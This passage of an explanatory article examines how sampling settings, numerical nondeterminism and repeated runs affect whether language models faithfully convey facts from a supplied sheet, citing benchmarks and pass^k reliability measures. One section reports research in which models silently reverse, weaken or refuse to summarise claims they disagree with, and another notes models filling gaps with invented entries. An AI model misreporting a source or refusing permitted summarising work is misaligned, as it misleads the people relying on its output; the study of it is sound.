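| Founding | 0.70 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Fall in revenue | 0.22 | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Director's departure | 0.08 | 15.2% | 1.2% |

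About 2.5 per cent of the articles omit the headcount. Half of these open with the director's departure, compared with only 8 per cent of all articles. That opening is acceptable, and an editor might well prefer it.

Now compare what the sampling settings do to the two kinds of error. For simplicity, treat the opening as a single draw and assume that the chances after it stay the same:

| Setting | Wrong year | Headcount missing |
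|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| $T = 0.7$ | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| $T = 1$, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 2.5% |
| $T = 0.7$, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 1.1% |

The lower temperature cuts the chance of the wrong year by a factor of ten, but the chance of omitting the headcount by only about a third. Top-p alone eliminates the wrong year but doesn't make the omission less likely, because the two most likely openings have a combined probability of only 0.92, which is below the cutoff, so top-p keeps all three. Both settings suppress unlikely tokens such as the wrong year, but the unusual opening is fairly likely.

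A capable model can do a lot to prevent such omissions. It can still attend to every line of the sheet while writing the last paragraph, and it can use a reasoning trace to list the facts it has yet to include. In the example, the 7 per cent would therefore rise towards the end of the article.

Bigelow and colleagues showed that one token can redirect a text. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer with greedy decoding, then replaced each token in turn with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to ten alternatives per token. For each substitution, they generated 30 new continuations and recorded the final answers. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common result until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" rather than "Robin". After that, nearly all the continuations ended with Mia Sara. In a mathematics problem, the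 most common answer changed depending on whether the model opened a bracket.

Even when each fork is unlikely, the chance of taking one grows over the length of a text. Across seven tasks, the average chance of completing an answer without drawing a token that would change the results was between 13 and 33 per cent. The researchers found abrupt changes in 63 per cent of the original answers to a letter puzzle, but in only 7 per cent of short stories and none of the answers about coin flips.

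They tracked final answers, so it is an inference that redirecting a text can also make it omit a supplied fact. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) reports that repeated summaries of the same document vary, and that three models differ significantly in how much. But it measures this variation in evaluation scores, which don't show which early choice led to a fact being left out.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a more direct hint in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies, changed a fact in the first sentence, and had the model write the rest again. The average number of facts after the first sentence fell from 60.4 to 58.6, and some details disappeared. An altered opening can therefore change which facts follow, but the drop was only 3 per cent, and the model was writing from memory.

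Models also omit supplied facts when there is no random draw. Kochelka and colleagues used greedy decoding, and their automatic judge found a source fact missing in 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of texts by large models and in 7 to 10 per cent of texts by small ones. Each text had to convey at most nine facts, and faithfulness generally declined as the number of facts grew. Random choice therefore explains why a fact is present in one run and missing in another, but not why a model leaves a fact out every time.

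### Why a slip persists

Each token depends on the ones before it, and the procedure never goes back to correct a wrong one. The model can add a correction later, but it learned from mostly consistent texts, so a continuation that fits the error is usually more probable than one that retracts it. Bigelow and colleagues compare this with a storyteller who says "hole" instead of "hotel". A person is unlikely to change the story to match the mistake, but a language model might.

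Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning and gave them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models began with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning, more than 95 per cent of the time, and were often wrong. They then produced false justifications for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not a prime number and gave the false factorisation 13 × 745.

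In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model about each of its false claims alone. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent, so lack of knowledge can't account for most of the false claims.

In one of the three sets of questions, the prompt supplied the facts. It listed 12 flights between cities identified by letters and asked whether a series of flights led from one particular city to another. No such route existed, but GPT-4 answered one question with "Yes", and that first word led it to give a route with a flight from City K to City G that was not on the list. When shown the same list in a new conversation, it correctly replied that there was no flight from City K to City G.

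Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, and temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave similarly high error rates. Errors therefore snowball because the model conditions on the text so far, not because of randomness, though a random choice can introduce the first error. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but nearly all the remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

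These questions tend to elicit a premature answer, so they may exaggerate the effect in ordinary writing. Two studies of longer texts disagree about its size. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. The ratio stayed above 1 under greedy decoding and also in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a comparison meant to account for difficult topics.

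The larger model was more reliable in both situations, although the title suggests the opposite. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the ratios imply about 50 per cent for the larger model and 80 per cent for the smallest.

Zhao and colleagues found that planting an error in the first sentence of GPT-4o's output had almost no effect on the accuracy of later sentences. The share of correct facts fell from 92.0 to 91.5 per cent in the second sentence, but rose from 90.8 to 91.2 per cent across all sentences after the first.

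The most likely explanation is that an error spreads when later statements depend on it. A model that wrongly answers "Yes" to a question about a flight connection can only support that answer with a false route. An actor's wrong birth date, Zhao and colleagues' example of a planted error, has little bearing on which films the actor made. Some of the clustering that Chakrabarti measured may also come from passages where the model has little information, even within a mixed answer.

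Errors can also persist across a conversation. In HalluHard, each model answered a question and two follow-ups with the whole conversation in its context. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, which Fan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models condition on their own mistakes. The overall error rate rose from turn to turn in the tasks that required citations but fell in programming, where the follow-up questions became narrower, so the kind of question evidently matters too. The tasks rely largely on facts that the models recalled or searched for, and a single article has no follow-up turns, so the figures are only a loose guide to the press officer's case.

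*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on writing from a source. It divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. For Llama 3.1 8B with sources of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Of the four models tested, only Mistral 7B showed no such decline. Towards the end of a summary, the Llama model's attention shifted to the text it had already written, while Mistral's stayed more even. This fits the idea that a model's own words gradually weaken the source's influence on what it writes, but it is a correlation among a few small models.

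For the pump company, the damage from an error would depend on which fact is wrong. A wrong headcount would probably affect nothing else. But if the model draws "rose" when the sheet shows that revenue fell, later sentences may mention growth, credit the chief executive with it and present the second plant as its result. Because those sentences agree with the error, a reader could find it only by comparing the article with the sheet.

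## What remains when the randomness is turned off

If chance decides whether an article keeps a fact, setting the temperature to zero is only a limited remedy. The program then always takes the most likely token, but on most services repeated runs still give different texts. Even a text that comes out the same every time can contain the same error every time.

### Who can still set the temperature

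Like Google and Anthropic, OpenAI has restricted the temperature setting, for its GPT-5 reasoning models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message returned for a temperature of 0.2: the model supports only the default value of 1. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user tested several models and found that GPT-5 and its two smaller versions rejected the setting, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason before answering, accepted it. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI accepts a temperature only if the developer turns reasoning off, so a press officer using either model would have to choose between reasoning and control over the randomness.

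Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters for download) can still choose any temperature. Most of the evidence on temperature zero comes from such models.

### Why the text still varies at zero

Greedy decoding should give one text per prompt, because the same scores always lead to the same choice of token, but in practice the scores differ very slightly from run to run. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, includes a more extreme case, in which adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced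 102 different totals.

A token's score is a sum of thousands of products, so rounding affects all the scores. When a model computes its scores on a graphics processor (GPU), the software usually contains no step whose result depends on which of the processor's cores finishes first. The lab, a company founded in 2025 by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The usual explanation for why the order of the additions varies had been that a GPU computes parts of a sum on many cores at once and combines them in whatever order the cores finish. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he had believed something like this and finds the lab's case against it convincing.

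Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to other people's requests. A server processes many users' prompts together, in a batch, because this is faster. When the batch is large, each core can work through whole sums alone. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would return the same text for an identical batch, but a user has no control over how busy it is. Ordinary software lacks batch invariance, the property that the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

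A tiny difference in the scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then writes "butter". Sampling at temperature 1 is less sensitive to rounding at a near-tie, because the same shift would change the choice only about once in a thousand draws.

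The lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It submitted the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. At most eight of the 80 texts can have followed the rarer wording, so nearly all the variation arose at later near-ties.

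The lab then replaced the operations responsible with batch-invariant versions, which always divide a sum in the same way. For instance, they split a sum over 1,000 positions into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how many cores are free. With these versions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

This slows generation. In a test with a small model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one, 61.5 per cent longer than with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on the lab's work and brought the average slowdown to 34.35 per cent. They still recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and for reproducing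 results.

Besides batch size, the number and version of the GPUs can also affect the responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. Users of a commercial service control none of these conditions.

### Random and systematic error

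Suppose the press officer finds a service that returns exactly the same article every time. The article may still be wrong. To see why, consider how often each fact on the sheet would survive if the program drew its tokens at random. The per-fact success rate is the share of repeated generations from one prompt in which a given fact appears correctly. (Estimating it takes many generations and a check of each one.)

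A random error occurs in a minority of generations, so the success rate for the affected fact is high but below 1. A systematic error occurs in most or all generations, so the success rate is low, perhaps zero. These are two ends of a scale, and in the earlier invented example, omitting the headcount falls near the random end because 97.5 per cent of the articles mentioned it. If 95 articles out of 100 announced the second plant without mentioning the permit, that distortion would be systematic.

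At temperature zero on a deterministic service, a prompt always produces the same text, so each fact's success rate is either 1 or 0. If the condition about the permit has a success rate of 0.6 at temperature 1, about 60 of 100 sampled articles get it right. At temperature zero, the officer gets 100 copies of one article, so either all of them get the condition right or none do.

Greedy decoding can lower a success rate of 60 per cent to zero instead of raising it to 100. Suppose an article can open with the fall in revenue (probability 0.4), the founding (0.3) or the new plant (0.3). For simplicity, treat the opening as one draw, and suppose that the condition never appears after the first opening and always appears after the other two. Sampling then includes the condition with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. But greedy decoding always picks the fall in revenue, because it is the most likely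 single opening, and so always leaves the condition out.

Temperature zero helps with errors at the random end of the scale. In the earlier examples, greedy decoding would choose the correct last digit of 1987, and it would open the article with the founding, an opening that is almost always followed by the headcount. It makes errors at the systematic end slightly worse, because a fact that appears correctly in only one of 20 sampled articles will probably not appear correctly in the greedy one.

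The outcome also holds only for that exact prompt. If the officer rewords an instruction or moves a line of the sheet, the scores change, and a fact may switch from always right to always wrong. Whether the model gets a fact right therefore still depends partly on chance, through the wording of the prompt instead of the random draw. Turning off the randomness might hardly change the average error rate across many different sheets.

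The officer also loses a warning sign at temperature zero, because a second article is a copy of the first. At temperature 1, two articles may disagree about the plant, which shows the officer what to check. However, sampling reveals only errors that vary between articles, and a majority vote can't remove an error that most of them share.

### Does a lower temperature make models more faithful?

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this by asking 35 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, questions about supplied documents. The study used temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. All 35 models read documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, and those that could handle more also read sets of 128,000 or 200,000. The runs used 172 billion tokens, almost all of them input.

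To avoid using a language model as a judge, Roig used a program to fill a database with invented facts and write documents from it using templates, so every question had a known answer. Some questions asked for a fact found in one document, and a model's grounding score is the share of these it answered correctly. Aggregation questions required combining several documents, for instance by counting or adding. Other questions asked about things the documents did not contain, so any specific answer was fabricated. Roig's "faithfulness" score combines the grounding and fabrication questions.

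Counting each combination of model, document length and hardware separately gave 90 cases. This is how often each setting came out best:

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Faithfulness | 49 | 41 |
| Grounding | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication | 42 | 48 |
| Aggregation | 51 | 39 |

Grounding is the closest of these to the press officer's concern, because it measures whether a model correctly reports a fact it has been given. The match is imperfect because each question specifies which fact to report. The score therefore reflects misreadings and failed searches, but not the omissions a model can also make when writing an article.

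Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero, as is usually advised, can increase hallucination for the majority of models. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it compares zero with the best of three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first in about 22 or 23 of the 90 cases by chance, and for grounding it came first in 42. To benefit from a higher temperature, a user would also need to know in advance which of the three suited the model.

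Most of the differences between temperatures are small. On the shortest documents, a model's overall accuracy at its best and worst temperatures differed by a median of about 2 percentage points. The largest gap was 8.77 points, in a small Llama model, while the best and worst models were 72 points apart. Two servers of the same type, running the same model at temperature zero, gave fabrication rates of 24.0 and 21.6 per cent. A difference of about that size between temperatures may therefore be noise, and noise probably determined which temperature did best in many of the 90 cases.

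Some error remains at every setting. The highest grounding score on the shortest documents, at the model's best temperature, was 98.21 per cent. That model still answered nearly 2 per cent of the questions incorrectly, although the facts were in the text it was given.

One clear drawback of temperature zero was that some models got stuck on long inputs and generated text until they reached the length limit, similar to the old results with GPT-2. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14.05 per cent of its answers at temperature zero, compared with 2.05 per cent at temperature 1. The problem was negligible for most models on the shortest documents, and a sheet of 40 facts is far shorter than those.

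Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software, and developed the test method there, although none of the 35 models is the company's. Nobody has yet repeated the study with a different method. The study covered no closed commercial models, and Roig cautions that temperature may affect other tasks, such as summarisation, differently.

A smaller test does cover summaries by leading commercial models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (June 2026) compared human-written summaries with ones by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. They used greedy decoding for the main comparison. To check whether this choice affected the result, they generated new summaries of 120 source documents at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, and human annotators rated them without knowing who or what had written each one.

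On faithfulness, the human summaries won 68 per cent of the comparisons at temperature zero and 69 per cent at each of the higher settings. On informativeness, they won 71 per cent at temperature zero and 70 per cent at each of the higher settings. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced their detailed instructions with a single sentence, the human win rate on faithfulness rose from 68 to 74 per cent.

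With only 120 documents, this check could easily miss a difference of a few points. The win rate also measures which summary people preferred, not how many facts were wrong, so a rare error would barely affect it. The researchers did not test a temperature of 1, the only value that some services allow. Within those limits, their result, like Roig's and the stable error rates in HalluHard, suggests that lowering the temperature has little effect on average faithfulness.

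### When the model overrides the source

Some errors recur because the model has learned something that conflicts with the source. Kochelka and colleagues tested for this effect using obscure facts about Czech and Slovak places and people. They made false versions by swapping in other names, dates or numbers of the same type, and fictional versions by inserting invented names. Falsifying the facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 points. To check what each model had learned, they also asked it to classify every set as true, false or fictional. The best model was right 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

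Fictional facts lowered the score by 0.03 points. Among the large models, the average was 4.94 out of 5 with true facts and 4.92 with fictional ones. These differences may come from the judge, Kimi K3. On a sample that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points for true facts and by 0.16 points for fictional ones. This 0.19-point gap is larger than the 0.03-point effect.

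Disbelief clearly caused some errors. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. But an explicit order to treat every supplied fact as authoritative did not improve the average score, so disbelief was a rare cause of error in this setting.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect with more provocative material in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026). They studied alignment training, the later stage that teaches a model to avoid harm and respect social norms, and suspected that it also teaches models to change claims they should only report.

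Their test used 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. Both documents in a pair use the same template to present a claim as the finding of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models generally treat as true and the other contradicts it. The topics include health misinformation, social bias, false facts and mathematics. The researchers tested 22 models, counting versions from different stages of training separately. Each generated a one-sentence summary of every document by greedy decoding. Another model judged whether the summary reported the claim as written, and its yes-or-no verdicts agreed very closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.952).

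Every model summarised documents less faithfully when it was likely to reject their claims, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising 99.0 per cent of the documents it was likely to agree with but only 66.7 per cent of the others. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points for the version with 70 billion. On disputed political or historical questions, where a model has no firm position, the gap was close to zero.

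The count of unfaithful summaries includes refusals, reversed claims and weakened claims. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet refused to write a summary 46.6 per cent of the time and reversed the claim 1.3 per cent of the time. Readers can easily tell a refusal from a summary. The judge also counted a summary as unfaithful if it weakened "confirmed" to "claims", a change many editors would welcome when a medical claim is false.

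The results for Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, are more worrying. Before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, it silently reversed 6.2 per cent of the objectionable claims on safety topics. Afterwards, it reversed 46.9 per cent.

To test the cause, Zahraei and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without examples of safety-related behaviour. Without them, the model was more faithful on safety topics, by 7.5 points at the end of preference training, but slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics, so the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Safety training evidently explains part of the problem on safety topics, while much of the rest seems to come from the model's bias toward its own knowledge. In another experiment, they halved the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, by rebuilding the preference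 pairs so that the faithful summary was always the better answer.

Prompting was less dependable. An instruction to report only what the document states raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models, but lowered it for five of them. One reason is that the instruction ruled out separate notes of disagreement. Some models had been reporting the claim correctly and adding such a note, which counted as faithful.

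Both studies generated one greedy text per prompt, so neither measured how often a model gets a given fact right, and some errors might disappear under sampling. The paired design in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* still gives good evidence of a systematic cause, because the two documents in a pair differ only in the claim, and chance would not make every model less faithful to the same side.

The choice of material probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The Czech and Slovak facts were obscure and harmless, and the prompt restricted the models to those facts. The claims in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* either contradicted facts that models have learned well or were ones that models have learned to oppose, and the basic prompt was only a request for a summary.

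The pump company's sheet is much more like the Czech and Slovak facts. The figure of 412 employees doesn't conflict with anything a model is likely to have learned in training. The risk would be greater if the company were famous and had appointed a new chief executive after the model's training ended. The sheet would then contradict something that appeared many times in the training data, and the model might name the previous chief executive in an article at any temperature.

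### The case for and against deterministic inference

Exact repeatability is most useful to people who build and test systems. With a deterministic service, a developer who changes one line of a prompt and sees the text change knows that the edit caused it. An auditor can recreate the output that led to a complaint. Repeatability also helps in training, where small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that updates the model can destabilise learning. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for these differences, but ran smoothly with no correction when the two programs' numerical results matched exactly.

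Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism is the wrong goal because a single fixed output hides the rest of the model's distribution over texts. A prompt may look reliable when tested once at temperature zero, then fail when someone rephrases it or draws repeated samples. Rare but dangerous outputs are especially easy to miss with a single test. Determinism also weakens security, because an attack that works once will work every time.

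Much of this is an objection to judging a model by one greedy text, which repeatability does not require. SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. The user supplies a seed, the starting value for the random numbers, and the same prompt and seed always give the same text. A developer could run the press officer's prompt with 200 different seeds, get a wide range of articles, and recreate any of them later. This answers the objection about hidden variation, but not the one about attacks. Fixing a single seed only preserves one output, whether or not it is a good one.

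Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means getting exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the proportions stay the same, so if 97.5 per cent of articles mention the headcount today, the same share will tomorrow on another server. Semantic stability means the wording may vary but the meaning does not.

The press officer has little need for bitwise determinism, because they can save a good article as a file. They do need semantic stability, because every article must state all 40 facts correctly, and one text generated at temperature zero isn't enough to tell whether a prompt has it.

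## Measuring faithfulness over repeated samples

If one article announces the second plant without mentioning the permit, the press officer learns that the model can make this mistake, but not whether it happens in most articles or in one out of a hundred. A correct article is also weak evidence, since a prompt that fails nine times out of ten still produces a correct article one time in ten. To estimate the error rate, the officer has to run the same prompt many times and count the articles that contain the mistake.

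Texts generated from the same prompt can differ greatly in quality. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* had three open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters each write 100 summaries of one news article. An automatic measure, AlignScore, rated how well the article supported each summary on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst summaries by Google's Gemma 3 were 0.99 apart, so a test with one summary could have scored the model near 0 or near 1 on this article. The gap for Llama 3.2 was smaller, 0.78, but only because most of its summaries scored close to 0. These models are very small, and some of the variation may come from AlignScore itself.

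*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of one request on a system that writes long research reports. Two reports typically shared only about one in eight of the named entities that appeared in either. But the request left the choice of content open, so two reports with little in common could both be accurate. A fact sheet avoids this problem because it fixes in advance what every text should contain.

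### A table of facts and runs

The officer first fixes the prompt, the sheet, the model version and all the settings, including how much the model reasons before it answers. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study that ran each of its clinical tasks five times, calls a repeat under these conditions a "same-input rerun". Because the input stays the same, it can't explain a difference between two runs. The officer then generates $n$ articles, each in a new conversation, and keeps them all, including the bad ones. Finally, the officer compares every article with the sheet and marks each fact as correct, omitted or distorted. The officer has to settle the rules for borderline cases, such as "more than 400 employees", before the marking starts.

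Here are invented results for six of the 40 facts in ten runs, where O stands for an omission and D for a distortion:

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1987 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1.0 |
| 412 employees | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | O | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.9 |
| Revenue fell | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.9 |
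| Second plant needs a permit | D | ✓ | ✓ | D | D | D | ✓ | D | ✓ | D | 0.4 |
| Finance director leaving | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | O | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.9 |
| Chief executive staying | ✓ | ✓ | O | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.9 |
| **Facts correct** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | |

Each row gives the success rate for one fact, and each column shows whether one article is free of errors. The model got 50 of the 60 entries right, or 83 per cent, but only runs 2 and 9 have no errors, so only 20 per cent of the articles are usable under the officer's rule. Reporting only the 83 per cent figure would make the prompt look much better than it is.

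The permit accounts for six of the ten errors. Without those six, seven articles would have been correct, compared with only four if the other errors were removed instead. The officer should therefore start with the permit, perhaps by putting the condition first in that line of the sheet. The officer should then generate a new set of articles, because changing the prompt can also alter the success rates of the other facts.

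Rare errors matter more when there are many facts. If each of 40 facts independently fails in 1 per cent of articles, about 33 per cent of articles contain at least one error. A single fact that fails in a third of articles would affect about the same share of articles, but the officer could find it in the table and work on it. The rare errors would leave about four marks scattered over ten runs, so the officer would have no obvious line of the sheet to rewrite.

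The columns can also reveal errors with a common cause. Run 7 has two omissions, perhaps because its opening left no room for a profile of the company. The table doesn't track unsupported additions, so the officer needs another row for whether each article contains any.

### Passing once and passing every time

When each run is scored as a success or a failure, two measures summarise several runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It comes from programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it for customer service, where the company needs to get every customer's request right. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, completed about 61 per cent of their online-shop tasks in a single attempt,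 but its pass^8 was about 25 per cent.

If $n$ runs of a task include $c$ successes, the estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of groups of $k$ runs that can be chosen from the $n$ runs. Of these groups, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures. Suppose the officer has fixed the permit error and seven of ten articles are now correct. Ten articles form 45 pairs, of which 21 contain two correct articles and three contain two faulty ones. Pass^2 is therefore 21/45, or 0.47, and pass@2 is 42/45, or 0.93.

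Squaring the observed success rate of 0.7 would give 0.49 for pass^2. This method overestimates pass^2 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Both formulas assume the runs are exchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this holds when earlier attempts leave nothing behind that could affect later ones, which is why each article starts in a new conversation.

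Pass@k matters to the officer only if someone can tell which of the $k$ articles is correct. Pass^k applies if the company publishes $k$ articles and nobody checks them.

When a test has several tasks, researchers average each measure over them. The average then depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose one task always succeeds and another always fails. The average success rate is 0.5 and so is pass^8. If both tasks succeed half the time, the average is still 0.5, but pass^8 is only 0.004. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states the general rule:

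$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[p(\xi)^k\big] \ge \big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[p(\xi)]\big)^k$$

In this formula, $\xi$ is a condition the runs share, such as the difficulty of the task, and $p(\xi)$ is the success rate given that condition. A large gap between the two sides means the runs don't behave like independent attempts with one common success rate.

### Eight attempts at the same audit tasks

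Results from September 2026 show how large this gap can be. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, gave eleven models 45 tasks of the kind that accounting firms assign to junior auditors. In each task, the model had to fill in a spreadsheet, using the records of an invented company. These records ran to 179 files on average. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion, and there were about ten criteria per task. Each model made eight independent attempts at each task. These are the results for five of the models:

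| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

If every task were equally difficult for Claude Opus 5.5 and the attempts were independent, its pass^8 would be 0.69 to the eighth power, or about 0.05. The actual figure is 0.44, because the model passed some tasks every time and others never.

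With eight attempts per task, pass^8 is simply the share of tasks that a model passed every time, and 1 minus pass@8 is the share it never passed. The published figures therefore give these counts:

| Model | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 26 | 19 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but they fail differently. Kimi K3 had no task that it passed every time. It passed 26 tasks some of the time, succeeding in about half of its attempts at them, and its failures on those tasks are largely random. GLM-5.2 passed seven tasks in all eight attempts, so a user who knew which seven could have some confidence in it on those tasks. Both models failed 19 tasks every time, and another attempt at those is unlikely to help.

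Eight attempts can't reliably separate the groups. A task with a true pass rate of 90 per cent has a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight, and one with a pass rate of 10 per cent has the same chance of failing all eight. Some tasks in the "always" and "never" columns must therefore be ones the model passes only some of the time.

*SEATauBench* (2026) summarises the same difference as a ratio, dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. For the audit tasks, this ratio is about 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.6 for GLM-5.2 and 0.4 for Kimi K3. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks, reports pass^3 next to pass@3. The two were equal for GPT-6 Astra on one group of tasks, so each task succeeded all three times or failed all three times. They were also equal for GLM-5.3-Flash on another group, but both were zero, so consistency alone is not evidence of quality.

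*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also compares two settings by whether an agent solves each task every time. It uses McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose status changed between the settings, and compares the number that became fully reliable with the number that stopped being so. A press office with many fact sheets could compare two prompts the same way.

The audit tasks test much more than faithfulness. Auditors who reviewed the failures found that models had stopped at the most obvious document when a less obvious one held the details, and had relied on a client's own report where a bank statement would have been better evidence. The press officer's model has neither problem, since all 40 facts are on one sheet. When required information was missing, models also filled in the spreadsheet with whatever they had instead of leaving the item open. This failure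 is closer to the officer's case, where a model might invent a reason for the fall in revenue.

The pass rates therefore do not estimate how often an article would be correct. They confirm, on real model output, that a model can meet most criteria on average and still fail many of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84 per cent of the criteria but passed only 69.17 per cent of its attempts. The criteria cover only part of each spreadsheet, so even an attempt that passed may contain errors elsewhere.

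The results also depend heavily on the settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.61 per cent of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort, 43.61 per cent at medium, which was used in the main comparison, and 71.11 per cent at the highest. A success rate is therefore hard to use without a record of the settings.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A pass or a failure doesn't show how good or bad a run was. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, worked with scores from 0 to 100 instead. They ran each instruction ten times at temperature 1 and defined two measures on the resulting set of scores $S$:

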